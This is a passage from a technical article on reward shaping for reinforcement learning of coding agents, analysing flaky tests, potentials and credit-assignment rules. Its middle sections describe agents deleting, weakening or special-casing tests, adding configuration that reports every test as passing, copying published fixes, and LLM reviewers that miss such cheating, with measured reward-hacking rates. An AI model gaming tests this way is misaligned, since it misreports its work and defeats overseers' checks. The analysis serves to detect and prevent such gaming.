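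Rerunning only the failed tests removes nearly as much noise with fewer test runs. If the agent's edit has really broken a test, the test will normally fail again, so a single pass is good evidence that the failure was spurious. This is a simple case of sequential testing, the statistician Abraham Wald's method of stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Bhardwaj used it to compare versions of AI agents and reports 78% fewer trials than with a fixed number. However, rerunning only failures can hide unreliable code. If the agent introduces a race condition that makes a test fail half the time, one rerun lowers the recorded failure rate to 25%.

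Caching saves runs and makes errors consistent, but it doesn't remove them. Under SWE-MILE's hash check, an agent that only reads files gets no random rewards. A trainer could also store the test result for every hash, so that an agent that undoes an edit gets the same result as before. A wrong result would then stay wrong for the whole rollout, but it would still be a fixed number for that state, which is all the guarantee requires of a potential. The hash doesn't cover the clock or the machine, so a cached result doesn't prove that the code works.

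How much noise training can tolerate is unclear. In Li and colleagues' replay-noise test, scores fell only slightly when up to 10% of the replayed outputs were wrong. Averaging two alternative rollouts at each decision point, instead of using one, raised the score by 0.4 points without noise, 0.4 points at 5% and 0.6 points at 10%, so it helped barely more with noise than without it. These differences are too small to settle much, because scores in runs with the same compute budget had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.8 points across random seeds.

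Their noise also differed from flaky tests in a potential. It changed the outputs that the agent saw during replay, while the agent still trained on a binary reward. Its errors were roughly symmetric, whereas spurious failures of P2P tests all lower the potential, and a fixed penalty increases the effect of each one.

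## When the agent can change the tests

Flaky tests make the potential wrong by accident. An agent can also make it wrong by editing the tests, which are files in the repository it is meant to edit.

### Deleted, added and weakened tests

The ten-test task starts with seven tests passing. Suppose each probe runs whatever tests are in the repository and computes the fraction that pass. If the agent deletes the three failing tests, the next probe finds 7 passes out of 7. The pass fraction rises from 0.7 to 1.0, so the agent earns a shaping reward of 0.3, the same as for making all three pass. If the agent instead adds ten tests that check nothing, the probe finds 17 passes out of 20 and the agent earns 0.15.

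Using a fixed list of named tests and counting missing ones as failures protects the potential against failed imports, and it also removes both of these gains. After the deletion, 7 of the 10 listed tests pass, as before. The ten new tests aren't on the list, so they don't affect the potential. Deleting a passing test now lowers the potential by 0.1.

The list specifies tests by name but does not fix their contents. An agent can keep a failing test and weaken its assertion, the line that compares the actual result with the expected one, until any result passes. It can also change the test configuration, the settings the test runner loads at startup, so that the reported results no longer depend on the code. Changing the configuration does more damage because it also hides regressions, so the potential stays at 1.0 whatever the agent breaks afterwards.

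The trainer can undo weakened assertions by restoring the original test files before every probe and before the final grading, but this works only for the files it restores. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), an audit of agent benchmarks, describes such a gap in SWE-bench. The grader restores a listed set of test files but leaves any new files the agent created, so added test configuration can survive and turn nearly every result into a pass.

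The table gives the pass fraction after each kind of edit to the ten-test task.

| What the agent does | Any tests found | Fixed list | Fixed list, listed test files restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Deletes the three failing tests | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Adds ten trivial tests | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Weakens the three failing tests | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Adds configuration that reports every test as passing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
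| Writes code that recognises the three tests | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last row, special-casing, involves no edit to the tests. The code returns the expected answer for the inputs that the tests use and stays wrong for all others. Restoring files can't prevent this, but special-casing works only if the agent knows or guesses what the tests check.

### What the guarantee covers

Letting the agent edit the tests does not by itself break the invariance guarantee. The test files are part of the repository and therefore part of the state, so the pass fraction of the repository's current tests still depends only on the state. This makes it a valid potential, though a misleading one. If the trainer computes the binary reward from tests the agent cannot change and sets the final potential to 0, the best policies are the same as without shaping.

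The next table shows the total reward for four rollouts under this arrangement and two faulty ones. All three compute the potential from the editable test suite, with no fixed list of tests.

| What the agent does before submitting | Protected reward, final potential 0 | Reward from the edited suite, final potential 0 | Protected reward, final potential kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0 |
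| Deletes the three failing tests | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Repairs two of the three | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| Repairs all three | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

If the reward is protected and the final potential is 0, an agent that deletes tests earns exactly the same total reward as one that does nothing. It gains 0.3 for the deletion and loses 1.0 at submission, for a net loss of 0.7, the same as the agent that changed nothing.

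If the trainer computes the final reward from the edited suite, deleting the failing tests earns as much as a full repair. The shaping guarantee still holds, but the optimal policies it preserves are those for a reward that deletion earns in full. Because deletion always earns that reward, it has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt on every task the agent isn't certain to solve.

Keeping the final potential does harm even when the binary reward is protected, because deleting the three failing tests then earns more than repairing two of them. A full repair still earns the most, but the agent does best by attempting the repair and then deleting any tests that still fail. Suppose the repair succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise leaves seven tests passing. Without deletion, the expected total is 0.3 × 1.3 = 0.39. Deleting the failing tests after an unsuccessful attempt raises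 it to 0.60.

Step-level credit can also teach the agent to delete tests even when the reward and the final potential are both correct. The loss that cancels the gain from deletion comes only at submission, perhaps dozens of turns later. If the training algorithm credits each action mainly with its own immediate reward, the deletion is credited with +0.3 and the submit action with the loss. The update then makes deletion more likely, although deletion doesn't increase the rollout's total reward. SWE-MILE deducts nothing at submission, so the gain would never be cancelled, and the method depends on preventing the agent from changing the tests.

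The simplest way to avoid all three problems is to compute the potential from the same protected tests as the final reward. This also brings the potential closer to the ideal described by Ng and colleagues, which is the agent's best chance of success from the current state. Deleting a test that the grader will still run does not change that chance.

### How often models do it

The clearest measurement comes from tasks that no honest solution can pass. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* from 349 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 103 in LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive-programming problems, by having a language model rewrite some of the tests to contradict the task description. In the "one-off" version, one expected value is wrong; for example, a test might expect f(2) to equal 5 where the description implies 4. In the "conflicting" version, the suite expects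 both 4 and 5. For the SWE-bench tasks, they discarded any altered test that the original fix or an empty patch could pass.

The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback on failures. Their instructions were to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that looked wrong. The tests conflicted with the description, so an agent could pass only by editing them or writing code that contradicted the description.

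GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting tasks, o3 passed 49%, and all eight models averaged 38%. The rates were much lower on the short competitive-programming problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off versions.

Zhong and colleagues also had a model sort the successful attempts on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks by method. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of cases. GPT-5 and o3 also did this, but they often left the tests alone and wrote code that returned the expected result for each test. Restoring the test files would therefore stop most of the Claude and Qwen3-Coder successes, but far fewer of those by GPT-5 and o3.

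These rates describe what a model does when it can't pass honestly, so they are weak evidence of how often it tampers with tests on an ordinary task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do, gives a lower figure for tasks that have real solutions. On HCAST, METR's collection of software tasks, o3 got its score by exploiting the scoring or the task setup in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, this was more than 43 times as common, and on one task it happened in every run. METR suggests that this may be because o3 could see the whole scoring function in RE-Bench, though those tasks are also harder and use different tools. It also thinks the true rates may be higher, since each of its two detection methods missed cases that the other found.

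Even a 0.7% rate of cheating can matter in training, because the algorithm amplifies whatever earns reward. With eight rollouts per task, about 5.5% of groups would contain at least one rollout that cheated (1 − 0.993⁸). If the other seven fail, that rollout gets a leave-one-out advantage of 1, the largest possible. At this rate, the 9,600 rollouts of SWE-MILE's issue training would include about 67 that cheated.

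Newer models seem to do this less often, although the evaluations differ too much to compare directly. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a rate of 37.5% for that model on impossible coding problems, or 20.0% when the prompt told it not to exploit the tests. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%.

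The evidence on how much instructions help is mixed. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment with conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate was above 85% when the prompt asked it to pass all the tests, and 1% when the prompt told it to stop if the tests were wrong. With the stricter prompt, o3's rate was still 33%. On the SWE-bench version, the stricter prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. METR added instructions, such as one not to cheat, to a task on which o3 often exploited the scoring. It ran each prompt 20 times and saw almost no effect. Instructions are easy to add, but a trainer can't rely on them, especially since training may reward the agent for ignoring them.

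### Protecting the tests

Hiding the grading tests is the strongest protection, and most training pipelines already do it. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the pass rate on impossible tasks fell to nearly zero. But the agents also did worse on solvable tasks, because tests often contain details missing from the issue. Making the tests read-only restored performance on solvable tasks and stopped agents from editing the tests, which helped most with Claude Opus 4.1. However, agents could still write code that special-cased the tests.

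A potential computed from tests that the agent can read is likely to reach 1.0 before the program meets its specification. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel, each with a specification and a visible test suite. A second, hidden suite checked the same specification. Every frontier agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. One agent submitted a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs instead of a compiler.

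When the repository contains visible copies of the grading tests, the trainer can remove edits to test files from the agent's patch before grading, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. This can discard legitimate changes if the filter misidentifies test files. For example, Django's test client is part of the product but is kept in a package named `django/test`, so a filter that drops every path containing "test" would discard a correct fix to the client and give it a reward of 0. An explicit list of protected files avoids this problem, but the trainer has to build one for every task and include the configuration files.

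Cui and colleagues protect the tests during the rollout. If an action changes a protected test file, SWE-MILE rejects the action, reverts it, and applies the same penalty it gives for malformed tool calls. The penalty is 0.25, more than the 0.2 in step rewards that an agent earns for repairing every F2P test. Because the system reverts the edit, the potential doesn't change.

The penalty isn't a difference of potentials, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. It is harmless as long as forbidden edits never help to solve a task, because any policy that makes such an edit could skip it and succeed just as often. The penalty then only breaks ties between equally good policies. This condition fails on tasks where updating a test is part of the correct change. A formatting command that rewrites every file in the repository would also trigger the penalty, even if the agent didn't intend to change the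 tests.

METR warns against relying on penalties for detected exploits, because a model may learn exploits that the detector misses. It suggests fixing the scoring so that the exploit no longer raises the score. Rejecting and reverting edits to protected files achieves this for those edits, but special-casing can still raise the score because it changes no protected file.

A trainer could have another language model review each rollout for special-casing. When Zhong and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, the reviewers flagged 86–89% of the successful attempts on impossible LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench ones. In one case they missed, the agent was supposed to replace some deprecated database settings. It kept preferring them, as the altered test required, and explained this as backward compatibility.

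At that level of accuracy, review may not remove the incentive to special-case the tests. Suppose special-casing always passes the tests and the trainer sets the reward to 0 whenever the reviewer flags it, which happens 60% of the time. Special-casing then gets an average reward of 0.4, more than an honest attempt that succeeds 30% of the time.

An agent may also avoid the work by finding the published fix. Xu and colleagues try to prevent this by cutting off network access in the agent's sandbox and replacing the repository's history with a single commit, in both training and evaluation and for every method they compare. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects'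 commit histories. Even on hard tasks with no network access and no later history, nearly every model that Gui (2026) tested in *Coding or Cheating?* still tried to find the fix.

Both restrictions block legitimate uses. A developer may read a file's history to learn why a line is there, and may need the network to install a package. If the grader is also offline, it can reject correct patches. Ding and colleagues regraded patches that SWE-bench Pro had accepted, using its option to grade without a network. This option changed the grading conditions for only 59 of the patches, all in Go, and it rejected none of them. That sample is too small to rule out a rejection rate of a few percent.

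Ding and colleagues found that offline grading rejected correct patches when they examined 11 tasks whose reference solution updates a package. On 8 of them, even the reference solution failed without a network. When they supplied an offline copy of the packages that the reference solution needs, it passed on all 11 tasks, but 6 of 15 other accepted patches failed because they used different package versions. All six passed when the grader also had the packages they used. Ding and colleagues chose these tasks because they expected such problems, so 6 in 15 isn't a typical rate. But a trainer who checks an offline grader only against the reference solution would not notice these rejections, and each one gives a correct rollout the reward of a failed one.

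### When the correct patch needs a test to change

The test edits discussed so far were all ways to avoid the work, but developers also change tests for good reasons. Suppose the issue asks for the date parser to reject two-digit years, which it used to accept, and an old test checks that it accepts "29/02/24". The correct patch makes that test fail, so a careful developer would update the test in the same change.

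A trainer who treats every test that passes at the start as a P2P test would punish the correct patch. On the task with 4 F2P and 200 P2P tests, the patch makes all four F2P tests pass and breaks the obsolete test. Its pass fraction is 203/204, or 0.995, and its verification potential under SWE-MILE is 0.8975 instead of 1. With SWE-MILE's weight of 0.2, the patch loses only about 0.02 in step reward, but its binary reward falls from 1 to 0. If another rollout keeps the old test passing, perhaps by accepting two-digit years only in the case the test covers, it gets a higher reward for a worse patch.

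The trainer can remove most obsolete tests by running the whole suite twice before training, once on the starting repository and once on the reference solution. Only a test that passes both times counts as P2P. The old date test fails on the reference solution, so it doesn't count. If the reference solution comes with an updated version of the test, the grader should use that version, which counts as F2P.

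This list handles both legitimate and illegitimate edits by the agent. If the agent updates the old date test, the grader restores its own copy and the edit does not affect the reward. Banning all edits to test files is less fair, because it penalises the agent for doing what a developer would do. A trainer can limit the ban to files that contain tests still on the list, or restore the files without a penalty.

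Many projects expect a bug fix to come with a test that would have caught the bug, and some tasks ask for tests explicitly. Scoring the agent on a fixed list of tests ignores the ones it writes, so training gives it no reason to write good ones. Trainers can score the agent's tests separately by checking whether each one fails on the starting repository and passes on the reference solution, as a useful test for the bug should. This score belongs in the final reward because the binary reward doesn't measure test quality. If it were part of the potential instead, writing good tests would not increase the agent's total reward when the final potential is 0.

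### Tests that are wrong

Comparing the tests with the reference solution doesn't show whether they would accept other correct patches. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts at each task, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents with access to each repository investigated the tasks repeatedly and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

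The audit describes four kinds of fault, and each affects the reward differently:

- Overly strict tests demand details that the task never mentions, so a correct patch stays below a potential of 1 and gets a binary reward of 0.
- Underspecified instructions leave out a requirement that the hidden tests check, so the agent has to guess it.
- Misleading instructions point the agent towards behaviour that the tests reject, so following the instructions lowers the reward.
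- Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete patch reaches a potential of 1 and a binary reward of 1. The engineers chose this as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agent review for 4.1%.

The audit covers SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark, and doesn't measure any training collection. But many training tasks also come from public repositories, with tests that developers wrote to check one particular change. OpenAI gives this as a reason the tests are often too strict. Training collections probably have the same problem.

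A faulty test in training can directly reward tampering, as well as adding noise. A task with a wrong test is an *ImpossibleBench* task that nobody labelled as impossible. Suppose seven of eight rollouts write a correct patch, which fails the wrong test, and the eighth special-cases that test. The seven correct rollouts each get a binary reward of 0 and a leave-one-out advantage of −0.14, while the eighth gets a reward of 1 and an advantage of 1. With a pass-fraction potential, the special-casing edit also earns a step reward of 0.1 on a ten-test task. No choice of final potential helps, because the error is in the binary reward itself. Protecting the test file doesn't help either, because the test is already wrong.

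Such tasks are hard to spot from the training results alone. If all eight rollouts in a group pass 9 of 10 tests and fail the tenth, that test may be wrong, or it may check the hard part of the task. The pass fraction at least shows which test to look at, whereas the binary reward shows only eight failures. A trainer could use pass fractions to choose tasks for review, which would be much cheaper than paying five engineers to read every task. But this would miss low-coverage tests, where every pass fraction looks like success.

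Once a review confirms that a test is wrong, the trainer can quarantine it or drop the task, as with a flaky test.

Zhong and colleagues also told the agent that if it found an error in the task, it should end the run by submitting a fixed phrase asking for human help. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this lowered GPT-5's pass rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. It also slightly lowered performance on the solvable tasks. The instruction helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

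The trainer must also choose a reward for stopping. If stopping earns 0, the same as a failed patch, the agent has no reason to stop when special-casing would earn 1. If it earns 0.1, stopping has the higher expected reward on every task where the agent's chance of success is below 10%, including difficult tasks with good tests. Stopping also ends the rollout, so it needs a final potential of 0, like every other ending.

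## Passing the step reward to the training algorithm

With protected tests and regular probes, a trainer can compute the potential of every state in a rollout and the shaping reward of every action. Training also needs an advantage for each action, and the rule used to compute advantages from rewards determines whether an edit that breaks a test is penalized.

The table uses the ten-test rollout again, in which the second edit broke three tests and the third repaired them and solved the task. Here γ = 1 and the final potential is 0. When the agent submits, the potential drops from 1.0 to 0 and the agent receives the binary reward of 1, so the total reward for the submit action is 0.

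| Action | Potential before | Reward for the action | Total for the rollout | Reward from the action to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read files | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| First edit | 0.7 | +0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Second edit (breaks three tests) | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Third edit | 0.6 | +0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Submit | 1.0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

An algorithm that computes one advantage per rollout uses only the total of the step rewards, so the second edit gets the same advantage as the others. Up to a constant, that total is the binary reward, or the binary reward plus the pass-rate reward if the trainer keeps the final potential. Running the tests once at the end would therefore have given the same update.

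### Counting rewards from each action to the end

An action can't have caused the rewards that came before it, so many algorithms credit it only with the rewards from that point on. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, worked out this sum for shaped rewards. With γ = 1 and a final potential of 0, all the potentials after the action cancel and leave

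R − Φ(s)

where R is the binary reward and s is the state before the action.

The second edit receives 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, less than the first edit's 0.3 only because the agent made the two edits in different states. Had the agent repaired the tenth test directly, that edit would also have received 0.1. Breaking three tests therefore carries no penalty as long as the agent still solves the task. It is penalized only if it makes success less likely, as the invariance guarantee requires.

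The potential acts here as a baseline. Schulman and colleagues show that subtracting a number fixed before the action leaves the average update unchanged, but it does change the noise, and a poor baseline increases it. Suppose an agent has a pass fraction of 0.9, used as its potential, but only a 10% chance of solving the task. The mean squared value of R is 0.10. Subtracting the true chance of success lowers it to 0.09, while subtracting the pass fraction raises it to 0.73, because the agent gets −0.9 nine times out of ten. A potential that starts near 0, such as SWE-MILE's verification potential, would add less noise here.

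When every rollout in a group fails, this rule gives each action −Φ(s) instead of 0, but that doesn't show which action was better. Any action taken in that state would have received the same −Φ(s) after a failure, so these advantages cancel on average and only add noise.

### Shortening the horizon

To make the breaking edit pay, the trainer has to give later rewards less weight. Generalized advantage estimation, the method of Schulman and colleagues, multiplies each reward by an extra factor λ, between 0 and 1, for every step that separates it from the action. The second edit then receives −0.3 + 0.4λ:

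- With λ = 1 it gets +0.1, as before.
- With λ = 0.9 it gets +0.06.
- With λ = 0.5 it gets −0.1.
- With λ = 0 it gets −0.3, its own reward and nothing else.

The repair came on the next step. If it had come twenty steps later, the breaking edit would have been left with about −0.16 even at λ = 0.95.

With λ below 1, the estimate is generally biased unless the potential equals the reward that the current agent can expect from each state. Schulman and colleagues train a neural network to predict that reward and use its output as the potential. The pass fraction is a much cruder prediction. Suppose a patch passes nine of ten tests but needs a rewrite to pass the tenth, and the first edit of the rewrite breaks eight tests. The edit raises the chance of success, but with λ = 0 it gets −0.8, while reading another file gets 0. More data won't correct this bias, which is why Schulman and colleagues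 consider bias more harmful than noise.

Penalizing an edit for breaking tests is therefore sound only to the extent that broken tests predict failure. They often do, but the exceptions are refactorings and rewrites, which matter most on hard tasks.

Q-learning, an older method, handles the same penalty differently. The agent keeps a table with an estimated return for each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action it took towards the immediate reward plus the best estimate for the next state. In the ten-test task, an agent whose table starts at 0 first learns that the breaking edit is worth −0.3. Once it has learned that the repair is worth +0.4, it raises its estimate for the breaking edit to +0.1. This fits Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and initial values, since experience removes the early penalty as it would correct any other starting estimate.

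A language model trained with one of the rules below has no such table, so nothing later offsets the deduction. Even for Q-learning, *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) treats the equivalence as holding only under unrealistically strict conditions. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that, even with a perfect potential, how quickly an agent learned to cross a 25 × 25 grid depended on the starting values in its table.

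### SWE-MILE's credit rule

Cui and colleagues keep the binary reward separate from the step rewards. Every action starts with the rollout's leave-one-out advantage, and SWE-MILE adds a credit for the step:

C_t = r_t + 0.2 · Σ_{u>t} 0.9^(u−t) · r_u

Here r_t is the change in potential at step t. The sum credits earlier actions with a share of later changes, because a correct edit usually depends on the searching and reading before it. For example, repairing one of four F2P tests gives a reward of 0.05, and a file read five steps earlier is credited with about 0.006.

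Suppose an edit lowers the potential by D and the agent repairs the damage k steps later. The breaking edit receives

−D · (1 − 0.2 · 0.9^k)

and the repairing edit receives +D. The table shows the result for an edit that breaks 20 of 200 P2P tests, for which D = 0.03.

| Steps until the repair | Share of the loss charged | Credit for the breaking edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | −0.0246 |
| 5 | 88% | −0.0265 |
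| 10 | 93% | −0.0279 |
| 20 | 98% | −0.0293 |
| Never repaired | 100% | −0.0300 |

A quick repair refunds at most 18% of the loss, so this rule does make the breaking edit pay.

SWE-MILE's credit is no longer potential-based shaping in the strict sense. When the terms are collected, the credit equals a weighted average of the potentials after the action, minus the potential before the action. The state immediately after the action has 82% of the weight, and all later states share the other 18%. Under strict shaping with a final potential of 0, the potentials after the action have no weight. SWE-MILE's credit instead favours actions that quickly lead to a state with more passing tests, whether or not that state is a good one to finish from.

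The outcome advantage limits how much harm this can do. Cui and colleagues run 16 rollouts per task. If 4 succeed, each successful rollout has an outcome advantage of 1 − 3/15 = 0.8. If an edit in one of them breaks 20 tests and the agent repairs them five steps later, the edit's advantage is 0.77, so training still makes it more likely, only slightly less so than the neighbouring steps. Even breaking all 200 P2P tests lowers the advantage by only 0.12.

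The credit can change the sign of an action's total advantage when the outcome advantage is small. If 1 of 16 rollouts succeeds, each failure has an outcome advantage of −0.07. An edit in a failed rollout that repairs two of the four F2P tests earns +0.10, so its total is +0.03 and training reinforces it. A single advantage per rollout can't reward useful work like this in a failed rollout.

SWE-MILE does not use this credit when all 16 rollouts fail. On issue tasks, Cui and colleagues remove any group whose rollouts all have the same outcome and return the task to the pool to retry later with an updated model. Difficult tasks get two attempts and easy ones get one. The filter discards the groups in which only step rewards would have provided information.

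Cui and colleagues also avoid normalising the credit across rollouts. They argue that steps in different rollouts aren't comparable and that shared statistics would mix the outcome reward with the step rewards. Bahrpeyma likewise says that the guarantee needs to be examined separately when rewards are normalised, as they are in modern training.

### Clipped changes on whole-repository tasks

On whole-repository tasks, SWE-MILE's cap (a gain of 3 tests or a loss of 6 per step, times 0.1) leaves a profit when an agent breaks tests in one edit and repairs them in several. The credit rule decides which actions receive that profit. Suppose one edit breaks 10 tests and the next four edits repair 3, 3, 3 and 1. (The edits must not all change the same files, or SWE-MILE would merge their probes.)

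| Edit | Change in passing tests | Step reward | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the code | −10 | −0.6 | −0.44 |
| First repair | +3 | +0.3 | +0.42 |
| Second repair | +3 | +0.3 | +0.37 |
| Third repair | +3 | +0.3 | +0.32 |
| Fourth repair | +1 | +0.1 | +0.10 |

The step rewards sum to +0.4, although the repository is back where it began.

The breaking edit still loses 0.44, and because the algorithm credits each action separately, the update makes that edit less likely. This gives more protection against the exploit than the summed reward would imply. But some of the exploit's gain also goes to earlier actions. The action just before the break gets +0.036 instead of the −0.036 it would get without the cap, so training slightly encourages whatever led up to the break.

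The cap on gains creates a second incentive, to split work into small edits. An edit that makes 40 tests pass earns 0.3, the same as one that makes 3 pass, but an agent that spreads the same 40 tests over 14 edits earns 4.0. Both incentives follow from the published formula. Cui and colleagues report no agent that learned to break and repair code to earn more reward, and their trained agent took fewer turns than those trained with the rival methods, which is evidence that it did not deliberately split its work.

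### CodeLift's credit for the score reached

CodeLift cuts a rollout into slices at its snapshots, and every action in a slice receives

A = S − b

where S is the weighted test score at the end of the slice and b is the mean final score of the other rollouts. The credit depends on how good the state is, and the change in score doesn't appear in it.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the rule with five rollouts for one task. The fifth rollout has two snapshots and a final patch, and the other four have a mean final score of 0.25.

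| End of slice | Score | Change in score | CodeLift's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First snapshot | 0.5 | | +0.25 |
| Second snapshot | 0.8 | +0.3 | +0.55 |
| Final patch | 0.7 | −0.1 | +0.45 |

The last slice made the code worse and still receives +0.45. Conversely, a slice that raises the score from 0.1 to 0.5 receives −0.1 if the other rollouts average 0.6.

The +0.45 is the sum of the slice's own change, −0.1, and the lead the rollout already had over its peers, 0.8 − 0.25 = +0.55. The lead was fixed before the slice began, so it acts as a baseline and would cancel over many rollouts that continued from the same state. Slices that lost 0.1 would then do worse than those that kept the score at 0.8. In practice, rollouts in a large repository rarely reach matching states, so a single update makes the harmful edits more likely because the rollout was ahead when the agent made them.

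The earlier NumPy and aiohttp rollouts, one ending in a regression and the other in a repair, show how the rules differ. The table calculates both the reward to the end and the change with the plain pass fraction as the potential, without subtracting the results of other rollouts, so the signs are easier to compare than the sizes.

| Slice | Tests passing | One advantage per rollout | Reward to the end | Change alone | CodeLift |
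|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NumPy: rewrite | 8 → 3 of 8 | −0.524 | −1.000 | −0.625 | −0.524 |
| aiohttp: missing import | 65 → 63 of 66 | +0.143 | +0.015 | −0.030 | −0.857 |
| aiohttp: import added | 63 → 66 of 66 | +0.143 | +0.045 | +0.045 | +0.143 |

All four rules penalise the NumPy rewrite because the agent never undid the damage and the task failed. They differ on the earlier work. The rule that assigns one advantage per rollout also gives −0.524 to the slice that had solved the task, while CodeLift gives that slice +0.143.

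The aiohttp damage was temporary, so the reward to the end doesn't penalise it. The change in the pass fraction penalises it only slightly. CodeLift's −0.857 is by far the harshest penalty, and it applies to the whole slice.

Slicing often changes whether a stretch of work gets a positive advantage. Xu and colleagues found that 23.4% of the intermediate slices in CodeLift's run went from a zero or negative advantage to a positive one, and 23.9% went from positive to negative. However, slicing gives few additional groups a non-zero advantage. On the same rollouts, the binary reward gave a non-zero advantage to 48.07% of groups, CodeLift's score for the final patch alone to 74.99%, and the full method with slicing to 75.02%, so almost all of the increase comes from grading the final patch more finely.

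The choice of advantage estimator affects how much weight the snapshots have. When Xu and colleagues use GRPO, they divide the comparison of final scores by the group's standard deviation, but add the snapshot differences without dividing them. On tasks where the final scores are close together, the division enlarges the final comparison, so the snapshots have less weight.

Their repository version of VeRPO, the difficulty-weighting method from competitive programming, has the more worrying side effect of discouraging agents from checking their work. It multiplies the reward for success by 0.95 for each candidate patch, and the agent creates a candidate every time it runs tests. An agent that submits without testing gets 95% of the reward, whereas one that runs its tests nine times first gets 60%.

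### Step rewards that depend on the ending

Another way to combine step and outcome rewards is to add the step rewards only when the rollout ends well enough. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, call this gated reward accumulation, or G-RA. Their outcome reward is 10 if the patch passes the tests, 0 if it fails them, −1 if the agent submits an empty patch and −2 if it never submits. On each turn the agent can also receive up to 0.4: 0.1 for correct formatting, 0.1 for a tool call that runs, and up to 0.2 for the choice of tool.

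These step rewards aren't differences in a potential, so an agent can collect them indefinitely. If they add up over the 15-turn limit, an agent that never submits gets 15 × 0.4 − 2 = 4, more than the 2 it would get for submitting a wrong patch on the fifth turn. Sun and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model without a gate. The total reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell, and the model learned to run search commands until its turns ran out.

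The gate sets the step rewards to 0 unless the outcome reward reaches a threshold. In the main experiment the threshold is 0, so any non-empty submitted patch opens the gate, even if it fails. The published formula contains a "less than or equal" sign that would block a reward of exactly 0, but in the text and the experiments 0 is sufficient. With the gate, the model submitted patches for up to 93.8% of benchmark tasks, compared with 47.6% before this training. It still solved only 0.2% of them, so the gate prevented the collapse without teaching the model to fix bugs. Giving step rewards only for solved tasks also prevented the collapse, but the submission rate rose more slowly than with a looser gate.

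A gate changes the invariance guarantee even if the step rewards are differences in a potential. Suppose the gate opens only when every test passes. In the ten-test task with a final potential of 0, every success gets a total reward of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 and every failure gets 0. If the trainer keeps the final potential, a success gets 1.3 and a failure still gets 0. In both cases, the expected total is proportional to the chance of success, so the best policy is the same as under the binary reward. This gate also removes the bias towards safe patches, because a patch that always passes nine tests now gets no reward.

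A looser gate like the one in G-RA, combined with a final potential of 0, can give the agent an incentive to submit nothing. Suppose the gate opens for any submitted patch, so that a failed submission totals −0.7 and submitting nothing totals 0. An agent with a chance p of having solved the task expects p − 0.7 from submitting, so it should submit only if p is above 0.7. The incentive arises because the shaping rewards no longer add up to the same constant for every ending. A penalty of more than 0.7 for submitting nothing would remove the incentive, much as Sun and colleagues' −1 and −2 do.

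*Ockhamareto* (2026) combines a gate with step credit for a related task, in which a model writes a suite of unit tests in a single answer. A gate judges the whole suite, and each test then earns credit for the deliberately introduced bugs it adds to those the suite catches. This division is natural because the tests can run separately. But edits to a repository depend on one another, so an edit's contribution is harder to isolate.

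The strict gate has a drawback on hard tasks, because it discards all the step credit from failed rollouts. In the aiohttp rollout the gate would open, and the trainer could penalise the missing import. In the NumPy rollout it would stay closed, so the edit that solved the task and the rewrite that ruined it would again receive the same advantage.

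## What training runs have shown, and how to judge one

Trainers add a pass-fraction potential to help an agent solve more tasks, but most experiments so far test only part of this approach. Some reward partial success once, at the end of an attempt, and others add credit for individual steps. SWE-MILE comes closest to the method because it rewards each action with the change in a potential that includes test results.

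### Partial credit on single programs

Li and colleagues compared the pass-rate reward with the binary one, holding everything else constant. They trained on 3,521 competitive-programming problems with 16 attempts per problem, then tested on 403 others. They used GRPO on three models and RLOO on one of the three as well. In the table, pass@1 is the percentage of test problems that one attempt solves, and pass@16 is the percentage that at least one of 16 attempts solves.

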